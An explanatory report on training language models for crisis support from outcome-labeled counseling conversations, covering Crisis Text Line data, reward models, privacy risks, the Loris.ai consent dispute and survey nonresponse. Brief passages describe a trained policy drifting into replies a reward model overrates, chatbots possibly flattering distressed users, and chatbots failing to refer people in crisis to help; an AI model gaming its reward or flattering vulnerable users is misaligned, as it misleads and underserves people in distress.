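# Learning Supportive Crisis Behavior from Outcome-Labeled Counseling Conversations

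## Crisis text services and the two ways of judging a reply

A text crisis service is a helpline that people reach by text message or web chat instead of by phone. The person in distress, whom researchers call the texter, exchanges messages with a counselor, usually a supervised volunteer. The service therefore has a full written record of each conversation, and some records carry an outcome label, which marks how the conversation ended for the texter. Researchers use these labels to find which counselor replies are associated with calmer endings. Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely on example replies and on judges' opinions of which reply is better. Outcome labels might also help train them.

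Much of the published research draws on one service, the American nonprofit Crisis Text Line. Its *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support* reports 16 million conversations since 2013, more than 11 million of them in the United States. People contacted the service over 1.5 million times in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and its *Annual Trends* lists relationship stress, anxiety and suicide as the most common subjects. Suicide was the most common subject among texters under 18.

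### How a conversation runs

Texters differ demographically from the general public. In Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), 45% of American texters were under 18 and 47% identified as LGBTQ+. Fewer than 20% identify as boys or men, according to Crisis Text Line's *Exploring Mental Health Trends Among Boys and Men* (2026). A model trained on these conversations would learn much more about distressed teenagers than about distressed men.

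The first two messages a texter receives are automatic. They invite the texter to say a little about what is wrong while the system finds a volunteer, which usually takes less than five minutes. Chief executive Dena Trujillo told Catherine Edwards in *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)* that when there is a queue, people at imminent risk of harming themselves or others go to the front. The platform matches texters and counselors at random, according to Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) in *Adapting from Downturns*, a study of how volunteers improve with experience. Random matching keeps some counselors from choosing the easy cases.

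Crisis Text Line volunteers must be at least 18 and pass a background check. Their training now takes about 15 hours over two weeks and includes videos, quizzes, role plays and observation shifts. In 2020 it took 30 hours, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020). Each volunteer commits to 200 hours of service, at four hours a week. According to Crisis Text Line's *Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers are overseen by paid supervisors who have a master's degree in a relevant field or comparable crisis experience. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless describe volunteers as having limited access to supervision and structured feedback. Perhaps supervisors mostly watch for danger and answer questions during a shift, and seldom have time to review a volunteer's technique afterwards.

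If a texter seems to be in immediate danger, the counselor and supervisor first try to work out a safety plan with them. The supervisor may call emergency services only if that fails. Supervisors do so in fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line conversations, according to a figure cited in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of young adults who had had suicidal thoughts.

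Otherwise, as Crisis Text Line's *Reach a Volunteer Crisis Counselor* describes, the texter and volunteer write back and forth until both feel that the texter is calm and safe, and an optional survey follows. Volunteers aim to help the texter reach that calmer state. They give no medical advice, and the service tells texters that it does not replace therapy or long-term counseling.

The average conversation had 25 messages in Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's study, 26 in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and 28, spread over about 45 minutes, in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Clark and Althoff (2016), in *How to help someone feel better*, found a higher average of 43 messages at a nonprofit text service, and *Empath* (2026), a study of conversations about grief with Black texters, found 56 turns. These last two samples include only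 texters who answered a question or survey afterwards. People who stay longer may also be more likely to answer, in which case data labeled from survey answers would over-represent longer conversations.

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies, seven of them on text-based help. Wherever counselors replied, suicidal distress fell by the end of the contact. But most of this evidence compares the same people before and after, which cannot show how much they would have calmed down anyway, and Spahn and colleagues call for randomized trials. The 39 young adults whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed valued the privacy of texting but disliked generic replies; one described getting a "very copy paste response". The wording of a reply therefore matters to texters, but it is hard to find out which wording helps.

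### Two judgments of one reply

Suppose a texter writes that her roommate has moved out, that she has not left the apartment in four days, and that nobody has noticed. The counselor could answer, "Four days on your own with no one checking in sounds really lonely," or ask, "Is there one person you'd feel okay messaging tonight?"

The sympathetic reply addresses what she has just said, while the question moves her toward a next step. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil treat this choice as a constant difficulty in counseling. A counselor who moves forward too soon can neglect the texter's feelings, but one who keeps returning to what she has already said may leave her going over the same troubles without making progress.

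One can ask a judge, perhaps a clinician, which of the two replies is better. The answer is called a preference rating. Both replies are to the same texter at the same moment, so differences in circumstances can't favor one over the other. However, the judge has to guess what effect each reply would have, because nobody sent both and the judge never learns what either would have done.

The other way to judge a reply is to wait for the outcome of the conversation. Suppose the counselor sent the sympathetic reply. After another twenty messages, the texter wrote that she felt calmer and would call her aunt in the morning, and she marked the conversation as helpful in the survey. Her rating gives the conversation a good outcome label. But the label covers every message the counselor sent, including any clumsy ones, and it doesn't show how she would have responded to the question about messaging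 someone.

### From preference ratings to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies that people have written or selected. The results depend on the quality of those examples, and this method gives the model no direct information about which of two passable replies is better.

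Preference ratings supply that information. The model writes two replies to the same message, a judge picks one, and the developers repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score. Writing *r*(*x*, *A*) for the score of reply *A* to conversation *x*, the usual assumption is that a judge prefers *A* to *B* with probability

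P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a preference rating can rank two bad replies without showing that both are bad.

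The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. The model being trained is called the policy. It writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model, so that the policy is trained to raise the average of

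*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *y* is the reply, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the policy gives it, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability the fine-tuned model gave it, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation of the judges. A policy under pressure to score well can wander into odd replies that the reward model happens to overrate.

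The procedure depends on the judges, and in mental health even experts disagree. For a ChatGPT update in October 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies while others rated replies from different models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Such judgments are useful, but a reward model trained on them would reflect a fair amount of disagreement about what a good reply is, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not resolve it.

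Developers could use outcome labels to select conversations that ended well and fine-tune a model on the counselor's messages, or to train the reward model to predict a good ending instead of a judge's choice.

### The case for outcome labels, and the first doubts

The main attraction of outcome labels is that they come from the texter. A clinician reading a transcript can judge whether a reply was warm or followed accepted practice, but is much less able than the texter to know whether the texter felt better. An outcome label also covers the whole conversation, so it can count against a counselor whose messages all read well but who makes no progress with the texter.

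Crisis text services can also collect outcome labels without hiring judges. Zhang and colleagues looked at the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 Crisis Text Line counselors. Texters had rated 29% of these conversations, or roughly 113,000. For OpenAI's update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies. This comparison favors outcome labels, because each one covers a whole conversation rather than a single reply, but the difference in scale is still large.

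The first doubt is about applying a conversation's single outcome label to every counselor reply. In a conversation of 28 messages, the counselor writes perhaps fourteen. One good question near the end may have helped the most, or the texter may simply have needed someone there for half an hour.

Many conversations also have no rating. A 29% response rate leaves 71% of conversations unrated, and at the service that Clark and Althoff studied, only about 15,000 of more than 80,000 sessions had an answer to the follow-up question. There is no reason to assume that texters who didn't answer resemble those who did. Someone who gives up halfway through has little reason to fill in a survey, so failed conversations are probably underrepresented. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 87% of the ratings were positive. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the outcome in the text itself. *Hanging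 in the Balance* (2025), for instance, counted a conversation as unsuccessful if the texter disengaged, that is, stopped replying before it had been properly closed.

The most serious doubt about outcome labels may be that some conversations go badly whatever the counselor writes. A texter whose partner has just died will probably end the evening in more pain than one who is nervous about an exam, and the counselor will have written quite different things to each. Simply comparing outcomes would wrongly attribute the effects of the bereavement to the counselor's words. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the counselor's behavior and the outcome. Preference ratings largely avoid it because the judge compares two replies to the same texter. With outcome labels, randomly matching texters to counselors removes only part of the problem.

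### Distress that goes to chatbots

These questions have become more pressing because many people now turn to chatbots when distressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is close to the 19.8% who had received counseling from a professional, and 63% of those who used chatbots this way had told nobody. Among US adults, a March 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year.

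Of the young people in RAND's survey who had taken such advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. The same caution applies to outcome labels, since a texter's helpfulness rating is a similar self-report.

In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in TIME on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. The description closely matches *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI researchers from the same month that tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. For each conversation, they also revised a language model's draft into a weighted checklist of what a good reply should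 do. Three language models then judged each chatbot's final reply against the checklist by majority vote. On a sample that clinicians also marked, this panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Models rarely wrote anything harmful and almost never moralized. They did much worse at de-escalation, or reducing the person's intense negative emotion. The median model met 46.0% of the criteria for this. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one action the clinicians had specified for connecting the person to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. This last result corresponds to TIME's summary.

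Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. Most of the failures were therefore incomplete or generic guidance, which is a real fault but less serious than offering no route to help. Longer replies also tended to score higher, perhaps partly because they have more room to satisfy a checklist.

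Rein and colleagues also showed 22 of the models a reply of their own that had failed a criterion beside another reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. Later they disclosed the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. By weight, 85.0% of the lost credit was on criteria that a model could apply correctly once told, even though it had not preferred the reply that met them. The experiment does not settle the clinical question of whether the models or the clinicians had better judgment. Either way, a developer who used such models to supply preference ratings could expect them to keep favoring replies that clinicians had marked down.

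Outcome labels might not do better here. DistressBench contains no outcomes, because its users are invented and their messages stay the same whatever the chatbot writes. Real crisis conversations do have outcomes, but services and researchers mostly record whether the texter felt helped or grew calmer. A texter can leave calmer and still not know whom to contact next time, and if the label records only calm, that conversation counts as a success.

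## Getting the conversations and protecting the people in them

Learning from how crisis conversations end requires many conversations, and Crisis Text Line does not publish its own. Researchers have to apply for access, and the service's conditions affect how large a model they can use, how many people can check their results and whether others can repeat the work.

### Applying to the service

Crisis Text Line spent nearly a year setting up an ethics committee and an application procedure before opening its data to outsiders. It promised to share data only with researchers at universities and research institutions, and never for commercial use. In *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*, Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019), many of whom had served on the ethics committee, drew lessons for other organizations from the 2016–2017 data-sharing pilot.

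Crisis Text Line's *Research & Impact* now requires the lead researcher to be a full-time employee of an academic or research institution. The project needs written approval from that institution's research office and from an institutional review board, which weighs the risks to the people being studied. Researchers should expect to spend at least three months on the data, and they must complete the same training as the volunteers. They must also be US or Canadian citizens, because the service runs background checks. As of August 2026, the service was not accepting new applications, so a newcomer who wants to use outcome labels would probably have to join a team that already has access.

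Access can also involve a contract. *Empath* used conversations shared under a signed data use agreement, which sets out what the recipient may do with the data. Its researchers received the conversations only after de-identification, the removal of names, numbers and other details that point to a person.

For *Hanging in the Balance* and the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Crisis Text Line removed the identifying details itself. Both teams stored the text and trained their models on internal servers, and only the researchers named on each paper had access to the text. Nguyen and colleagues sent none of it to outside language models, so they could not use ChatGPT or similar systems that run on the provider's computers. The *Hanging in the Balance* team deleted what the training had produced after finishing the analysis.

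### What the conditions cost

These rules protect texters, but they also weaken the research. *Hanging in the Balance* used a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to imitate counselors, and reports that working on secure servers limited the size of its models. Nguyen and colleagues used language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, and their main training procedure still took about two days on three professional graphics cards. *Empath* used a 3-billion-parameter model to label emotions. A better-equipped service could run much larger open models on equally secure servers, so this limit is partly a matter of budget.

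Nguyen and colleagues also had to do without a coding scheme that counseling researchers often use to classify messages. The scheme comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The most recent work applies it with language models that Nguyen and colleagues could not use for privacy reasons, and they had no hand-coded conversations of their own to test a substitute on.

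Human checking suffers more, in my judgment of the numbers alone.

Outside annotators could not see the text, so a single member of each research team checked that team's own method. For *Hanging in the Balance*, the researcher judged which of two moments in a conversation mattered more and agreed with the method on 16 of 20 pairs. For Nguyen and colleagues, the researcher judged which of two conversations had ended better and agreed with the model's scores on 47 of 50 pairs. With samples this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 58% for the moments and 84% for the endings.

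Projects that include clinicians or social workers can check more thoroughly. For *Empath*, two social work researchers annotated each of 100 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) used chats from Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention service that operates in Hebrew and Arabic. A certified psychologist labeled 5,038 counselor messages from 150 of those chats.

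Outsiders cannot repeat the Crisis Text Line studies on the original conversations. *Hanging in the Balance* and the study by Nguyen and colleagues, both from Cornell University, come with code and demonstrations on public data, so others can inspect the methods but not confirm the findings. Both studies use conversations from January 2015 to October 2020. The service has since halved the length of its volunteer training, so a model trained on these conversations would learn from counselors who had prepared differently from current ones.

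### Why removing names is not enough

Astrin and colleagues de-identified the Sahar chats in two stages. They first ran the Hebrew chats through HebSafeHarbor, a program that Israel's largest health-care provider developed to remove identifying health information from clinical and conversational text, and the Arabic chats through a model that finds names. They then searched both sets for fixed patterns, such as local phone formats, that the first stage had missed.

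The Arabic model is built on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people in distress may well write in dialect, so the model could miss names that a human reader would catch. Astrin and colleagues do not report how many identifiers remained in the conversations in either language.

Even if the software removed every name, the details of a texter's life could still identify her, and this is a larger problem than missed names. Suppose she writes that she is the only girl on her school's wrestling team and that her brother drowned a week before her graduation. The software would probably remove nothing, because the message contains no name, number or address, but anyone from her town would know who she was. Crisis conversations are full of such details because people contact the service about the worst things that have happened to them, and others often know about those events.

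*Hanging in the Balance* used timestamps to measure how long counselors took to reply. But timestamps also add to the risk, because a parent or partner who knew when someone had been texting could use them to pick out the conversation.

The same team paraphrased texters' messages by hand before publishing them. That is feasible for a few dozen examples, but paraphrasing 1.5 million conversations would require a language model, and somebody would still have to check the results. Heavy paraphrasing would also blur the details a good counselor responds to.

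### What a trained model can give away

A language model can expose the conversations it was trained on even if nobody publishes them. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to each next word in its examples. The model can predict a common phrase like "that sounds really hard" from general patterns of speech. Those patterns help less with a sentence that appears once and resembles nothing else, so the model may memorize it. Someone who later types the beginning of that sentence may get the rest.

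In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can reproduce private details from its training data. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 that looked likely to be copies, and confirmed that 604 reproduced training text. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some of the copied text appeared in only one training document.

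Fine-tuning carries its own risk of memorization because developers often train the model on a small, sensitive dataset several times. Savine and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied this with medical reports of drug side effects. They tried to determine which reports had been in the training data and tested whether the model would complete reports when given their beginnings. Models that predicted the text better also memorized more of it.

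Savine and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Memorization rose with the number of added parameters, though less steeply at larger sizes. Astrin and colleagues also used LoRA with a fairly small number of added parameters, which should limit memorization. However, they report no memorization test, so we don't know how much their model memorized.

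They also trained CARE to predict only the counselor's words, so it was never directly rewarded for reproducing the texter's. This probably protects texters less than it seems to, because counselors learn to reflect back what texters tell them. For example, a counselor might write "Losing your brother a week before graduation must have been devastating," which repeats the texter's most identifying detail in words CARE is trained to predict.

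Merely confirming that a conversation with a suicide-prevention service was in the training data can do harm, because it reveals that the person sought help. An attacker would usually need a good guess at the text, so a former partner who has seen some of the messages is a greater threat than a stranger.

### Limiting one person's influence

Tests can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none, because the tester may not have tried the right prompt. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Imagine running the same training procedure *M* on a dataset *D* and on *D′*, which is identical except that it lacks one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for any such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible trained models,

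P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A small ε means that the person's data can barely change the result. At ε = 0.1, including that person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.11, ignoring δ. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. The other term, δ, is a small extra allowance, which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

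To achieve this, developers change each training step. An ordinary step averages the adjustments, called gradients, that a batch of *B* examples would each make to the model. A private step uses

*g̃* = (1/*B*) [ Σ *gᵢ* · min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖) + N(0, σ²*C*²*I*) ]

where *gᵢ* is the gradient from example *i* and ‖*gᵢ*‖ is its length. The formula shrinks any gradient longer than *C* to that length, which caps the influence of a single example. It then adds random noise, N, to mask what remains. A larger σ means more noise and stronger privacy.

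The model becomes less accurate as a result. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022), Yu, Naik and colleagues tested models on judging how one sentence's meaning relates to another's. Accuracy fell from 90.2% without privacy to 87.8% at ε = 6.7. This loss is modest, but they could average out the noise across nearly 400,000 training examples, while Astrin and colleagues had 800 training chats in each language.

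Google's VaultGemma (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, had a stronger privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorization in the model but judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

In crisis conversations, performance would probably drop most on unusual cases. Clipping and noise suppress what a model could learn from only a few examples, so a privately trained model might handle exam stress well but respond poorly to a rare kind of bereavement.

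A developer must also decide what counts as one person's data. Astrin and colleagues turned their 800 Hebrew training chats into 12,100 examples, about 15 per chat, by pairing each counselor reply with everything that came before it. If training protected each example at ε = 1, the guarantee for a whole chat of 15 examples would weaken to ε = 15, which is practically worthless because e^15 is more than three million. The developer would need to limit the influence of each chat as a whole, and ideally of all chats from the same texter, though it may be hard to tell which chats share a texter after de-identification has removed the phone numbers.

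### A company that trains on therapy sessions

SonderMind, an American mental health company, has taken a different approach with its AI companion, Sonder. *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (Reed and Clarke, 2026) describes how the company, which has millions of sessions from its clinicians, fine-tunes a model on material derived from them rather than on the transcripts. After de-identifying each session, the company reduces it to what the paper calls "therapeutic dynamics", such as the technique in use and the structure of the exchange, and discards the specifics of the person's life.

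Reed and Clarke acknowledge that it is hard to decide how much personal detail to remove, because removing too little risks a leak and removing too much leaves nothing to learn. They report that memorization checks found no personal specifics in the model, but they give no figures and do not describe the checks, so readers cannot judge how thorough they were.

Distilled records would only partly suit learning from outcome labels. A record could show that a counselor reflected the texter's feelings before a calm ending, but perhaps not whether the counselor had identified those feelings correctly. Synthetic conversations don't expose real texters, but they have no real outcomes.

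### Consent and the Loris.ai dispute

Texters might object to how others use their words even if every technical safeguard worked. Crisis Text Line faced this objection over Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created and partly owned. The helpline gave Loris de-identified conversation data and insights from its volunteer training. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand sentiment in chats.

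Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and many people were furious. Eysenbach (2025) recounts in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, demanded an immediate end to the practice. The privacy group EPIC (2022), which had once called the service a "model steward of personal data", argued that commercial use of such conversations was wrong however well they were anonymized. It also pointed out that the service's website had ruled out commercial use in 2016 with the words "Never ever ever".

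Crisis Text Line defended itself in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* by stressing that it did not sell or share personally identifiable data with any company. This did not address EPIC's complaint. Three days after Politico's report, the service announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data Loris had received. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. It also put a plain summary at the top of its terms of service and promised to improve how texters give consent. A founding board member, danah boyd, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the board had concluded "we were wrong to share texter data".

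Trujillo (2025), the service's chief executive, later explained in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that the service had hoped to reduce stress in other settings and perhaps earn money for its nonprofit work, but made no financial gain. She wrote that it cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and required Loris to return or delete the data. Neither her reply nor the 2022 announcement addresses any models that Loris had already trained on the conversations.

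The dispute also drew attention to consent for research. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had described their access as "with the consent of the participants". Texters receive a link to the service's terms and privacy policy when a conversation starts, and using the service counts as agreement. Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, objected in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that research consent requires more than accepting terms of service, especially from people in an active crisis. Even boyd, who had supported research access, wrote that she knew nobody would read the terms.

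Eysenbach edits the journal that published both Pisani and colleagues' article and Reierson's criticism. He agrees that a link to terms is not necessarily informed consent, but argues that researchers can usually study de-identified data without it if an ethics board has assessed the risk. In his view, the service's main mistake may have been to promise never to share data commercially and then change that policy. His argument is a reasonable defense of academic research, but a weaker one of training a model for release, because a released model could carry traces of the conversations beyond the closed servers that the ethics board approved.

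Asking a suicidal person to read a consent form before talking to anyone could drive them away. A service could instead ask for permission afterwards, alongside its optional survey. That would make consent more meaningful, but it would exclude most people who leave early, who are already missing from survey-based outcome labels.

Reierson also argued that volunteers are research subjects. His point matters more when developers fine-tune a model on counselor messages, because the model learns to imitate the volunteers' writing. Trujillo responded that volunteers have to accept policies disclosing that anonymized data is shared with researchers. A volunteer could reasonably accept that data sharing and still object to helping build an automated counselor.

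Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, updated in April 2026, allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason", with no exception for commercial use or AI training. The service keeps identifiable data for up to seven years and non-identifiable data indefinitely. Texters can request deletion by sending the word DELETE, but the service cannot take back anonymized data it has already shared. Crisis Text Line ended its relationship with Loris, but the policy does not forbid a similar one.

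### What the law requires

In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health-care providers and their contractors. SonderMind treats its session data as subject to HIPAA, but a free text line staffed by volunteers will often not be covered. HIPAA also does not restrict data that qualifies as de-identified. An organization can meet that standard by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Software that removes the listed identifiers could easily leave the wrestler's message intact.

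The federal law on collecting data online from children under 13 does not protect children who use Crisis Text Line, because the service is exempt as a nonprofit.

European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Otherwise, an organization needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use health data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

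European regulators also apply the test to trained models. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is very little chance of anyone extracting that data from it, including through ordinary prompts. A developer who fine-tuned a model on European crisis conversations might therefore need good memorization tests to show that distributing it was lawful.

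Data can also outlast the organization that collected it. After the AI companion company Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). The following month, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said the winning bidder would receive user data, except that of users under 18, if the court approved the sale.

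## Outcome labels given by texters and counselors

The most direct way to label a conversation's outcome is to ask someone who took part. Services usually give the texter a short survey right after the conversation ends, but some ask the counselor instead.

### Questions for the texter

The simplest survey has one question. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) studied a nonprofit text service that asked texters "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" and received answers for 19.2% of conversations. The study counted "better" as a good outcome and combined "same" with "worse".

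Crisis Text Line's survey is longer. The first question is whether the conversation was helpful, yes or no. Texters also mark whether they now feel less, equally or more hopeful, depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal, and how much they agree that the counselor was genuinely concerned for their well-being. In *Crisis text-line interventions*, Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022) analyzed answers from October 2017 to October 2018. Of 380,850 texters, 85,877 (22.5%) answered at least the first question. This is a share of texters rather than conversations, so it is not directly comparable with the 19.2% above.

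Of those who answered, 86.5% found the conversation helpful, while 39.5% reported feeling less overwhelmed, 37.8% more hopeful and 27.6% less depressed. Gould and colleagues reported changes in suicidal thoughts only for texters whose counselors had recorded such thoughts. Of these, 46.1% felt less suicidal, 25.3% felt the same and 5.1% felt more suicidal.

The remaining 23.5% skipped that question but stayed in the denominator. Among suicidal texters who answered it, 60.3% felt less suicidal. A developer who coded skipped questions as failures would therefore mislabel many conversations.

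Combining "same" with "worse" in one label also makes it hard for a model to learn which replies do harm. Of the suicidal texters who reported no improvement, 83% felt the same and only 17% felt worse, so a model trained on the combined label would learn mainly to distinguish improvement from no change.

The rating of genuine concern has five levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024) collected 404,017 conversations with this rating from 2017 to 2023, each the texter's first. They had hoped to use all five levels, but too few texters chose the lower ones, so the researchers counted both levels of agreement as positive and everything else, including "neither agree nor disagree", as negative. Even then, 86% of the ratings were positive.

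The labels are so lopsided that a model that always predicted "positive" would be right 86% of the time without learning anything. Buda and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on positive conversations with the accuracy on negative ones, so that guessing would score about 50%. Their best model, which used measurements of the counselor's and texter's language and timing, reached 66.2%. Those measurements evidently leave out much of what determines the rating.

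### The counselor's score

Sahar, the Israeli chat service, has its counselors fill in a form after each session. They summarize the chat, record the suicide risk, and score the effectiveness of the support from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the counselor could not help, and 5 means the best possible de-escalation and assistance.

The advantage of counselor labels is coverage, because counselors can score the chats of people who left abruptly or would never fill in a survey. But counselors are then scoring their own work. Astrin and colleagues trained CARE on chats with a score of 4 or 5 and describe these as having "documented clinical success", though the documentation is a score from the counselor who held the chat.

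A counselor who misreads a texter during the chat is likely to score the chat based on the same misreading, and this is probably a bigger problem than vanity. For example, a texter might write "ok thanks, I'll try that" because he has given up on being understood. A counselor who takes this as agreement will end the chat too soon and then give it a 5.

High scores also seem to be common. Astrin and colleagues selected 1,000 chats with a score of 4 or 5 in each language, and their Arabic collection had 2,376 chats in total. At least 42% of the Arabic chats scored 4 or 5, so the label does not pick out a small group of exceptional conversations. Sahar could ask the on-duty therapists who monitor its chats to score a sample without seeing the counselor's score.

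Counselors are often unsure whether a texter feels better after a conversation. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, counselors judged that the user felt better after 56.1% of 4,573 interventions and did not feel better after 9.8%. They were not sure about the other 34.1%. Of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey, 82.6% agreed that they felt better, calmer or more relaxed.

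The gap between the counselors' and users' figures is small when the cases in which counselors were unsure are left out. Counselors judged that the user felt better in 85% of the remaining cases. The two samples differ, so the similar figures don't show that counselors and users agreed about the same conversations. They do suggest that a counselor's form should include "not sure" as an answer, because a five-point scale without that option forces unsure counselors to guess.

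### When most texters do not answer

Suppose that 19.2% of texters answer the survey and 80% of those report a good outcome. The 80% is only an illustration. If *r* is the share who answer and *p* is the share of good outcomes among them, the true share of good outcomes lies between

*r* × *p*  and  *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that everyone who stayed silent had a bad outcome, and the upper limit assumes that they all had a good one. Here the lower limit is 0.192 × 0.80 = 15.4%, and the upper limit is 15.4% + 80.8% = 96.2%. With Gould and colleagues' actual figures for helpfulness, the limits are about 19% and 97%.

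Collecting more conversations does not help. Ten times as many conversations with the same response rate would give the same limits, because the uncertainty comes from the silent texters and not from the size of the sample. Only a higher response rate or an assumption about those texters can narrow the range:

| Assumption about texters who did not answer | True share of good outcomes |
|---|---|
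| None | 15% to 96% |
| They did no better than those who answered | 15% to 80% |
| They did no better, but at least half as well | 48% to 80% |
| They did exactly as well | 80% |

The second assumption is plausible if people who give up in frustration tend to skip the survey. But it could be wrong, because people who feel fine again may skip it too.

Researchers can also use what they know about each conversation. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 conversations end with a goodbye and 400 stop abruptly. In the first group, 180 texters answer and 150 of them report a good outcome. In the second, only 12 answer and 4 of them report a good outcome. The raw rate of good outcomes among texters who answered is 154 out of 192, or 80%.

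Inverse probability weighting corrects for the imbalance by counting each answer in proportion to how rare such answers are. The chance of an answer was 30% after a goodbye, so each of those answers stands for 3.3 conversations. It was 3% after an abrupt ending, so each of those stands for 33. The weighted estimate is

(150 / 0.30 + 4 / 0.03) / 1,000 = 63%

The estimate has fallen by 17 points and now depends heavily on twelve people. It also assumes that, among conversations with the same kind of ending, the outcome does not affect whether the texter answers.

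In *Individuals who text crisis text line*, Pisani, Gould and colleagues (2022) compared texters who answered the Crisis Text Line survey with those who did not. They used 237 variables, including the counselor's risk assessment, the time of day, the length of the conversation and the words in it. The two groups differed noticeably on 21 of these variables, but weighting for all 237 barely changed the survey results, so the researchers reported unweighted figures.

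This is reassuring because, among 237 variables, some should be related to how the conversation went. But a texter who is too polite to complain may leave a transcript that looks much like a satisfied texter's, and weighting cannot correct for that. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could still bias the results.

The analysis also left out conversations in which a counselor called emergency services, because Crisis Text Line sends no survey after them. Some of the texters in the most danger therefore never label their conversations. Crisis Text Line also did not give the researchers surveys from very short conversations, reasoning that those texters had not really engaged. Some of them may have left because the first replies put them off.

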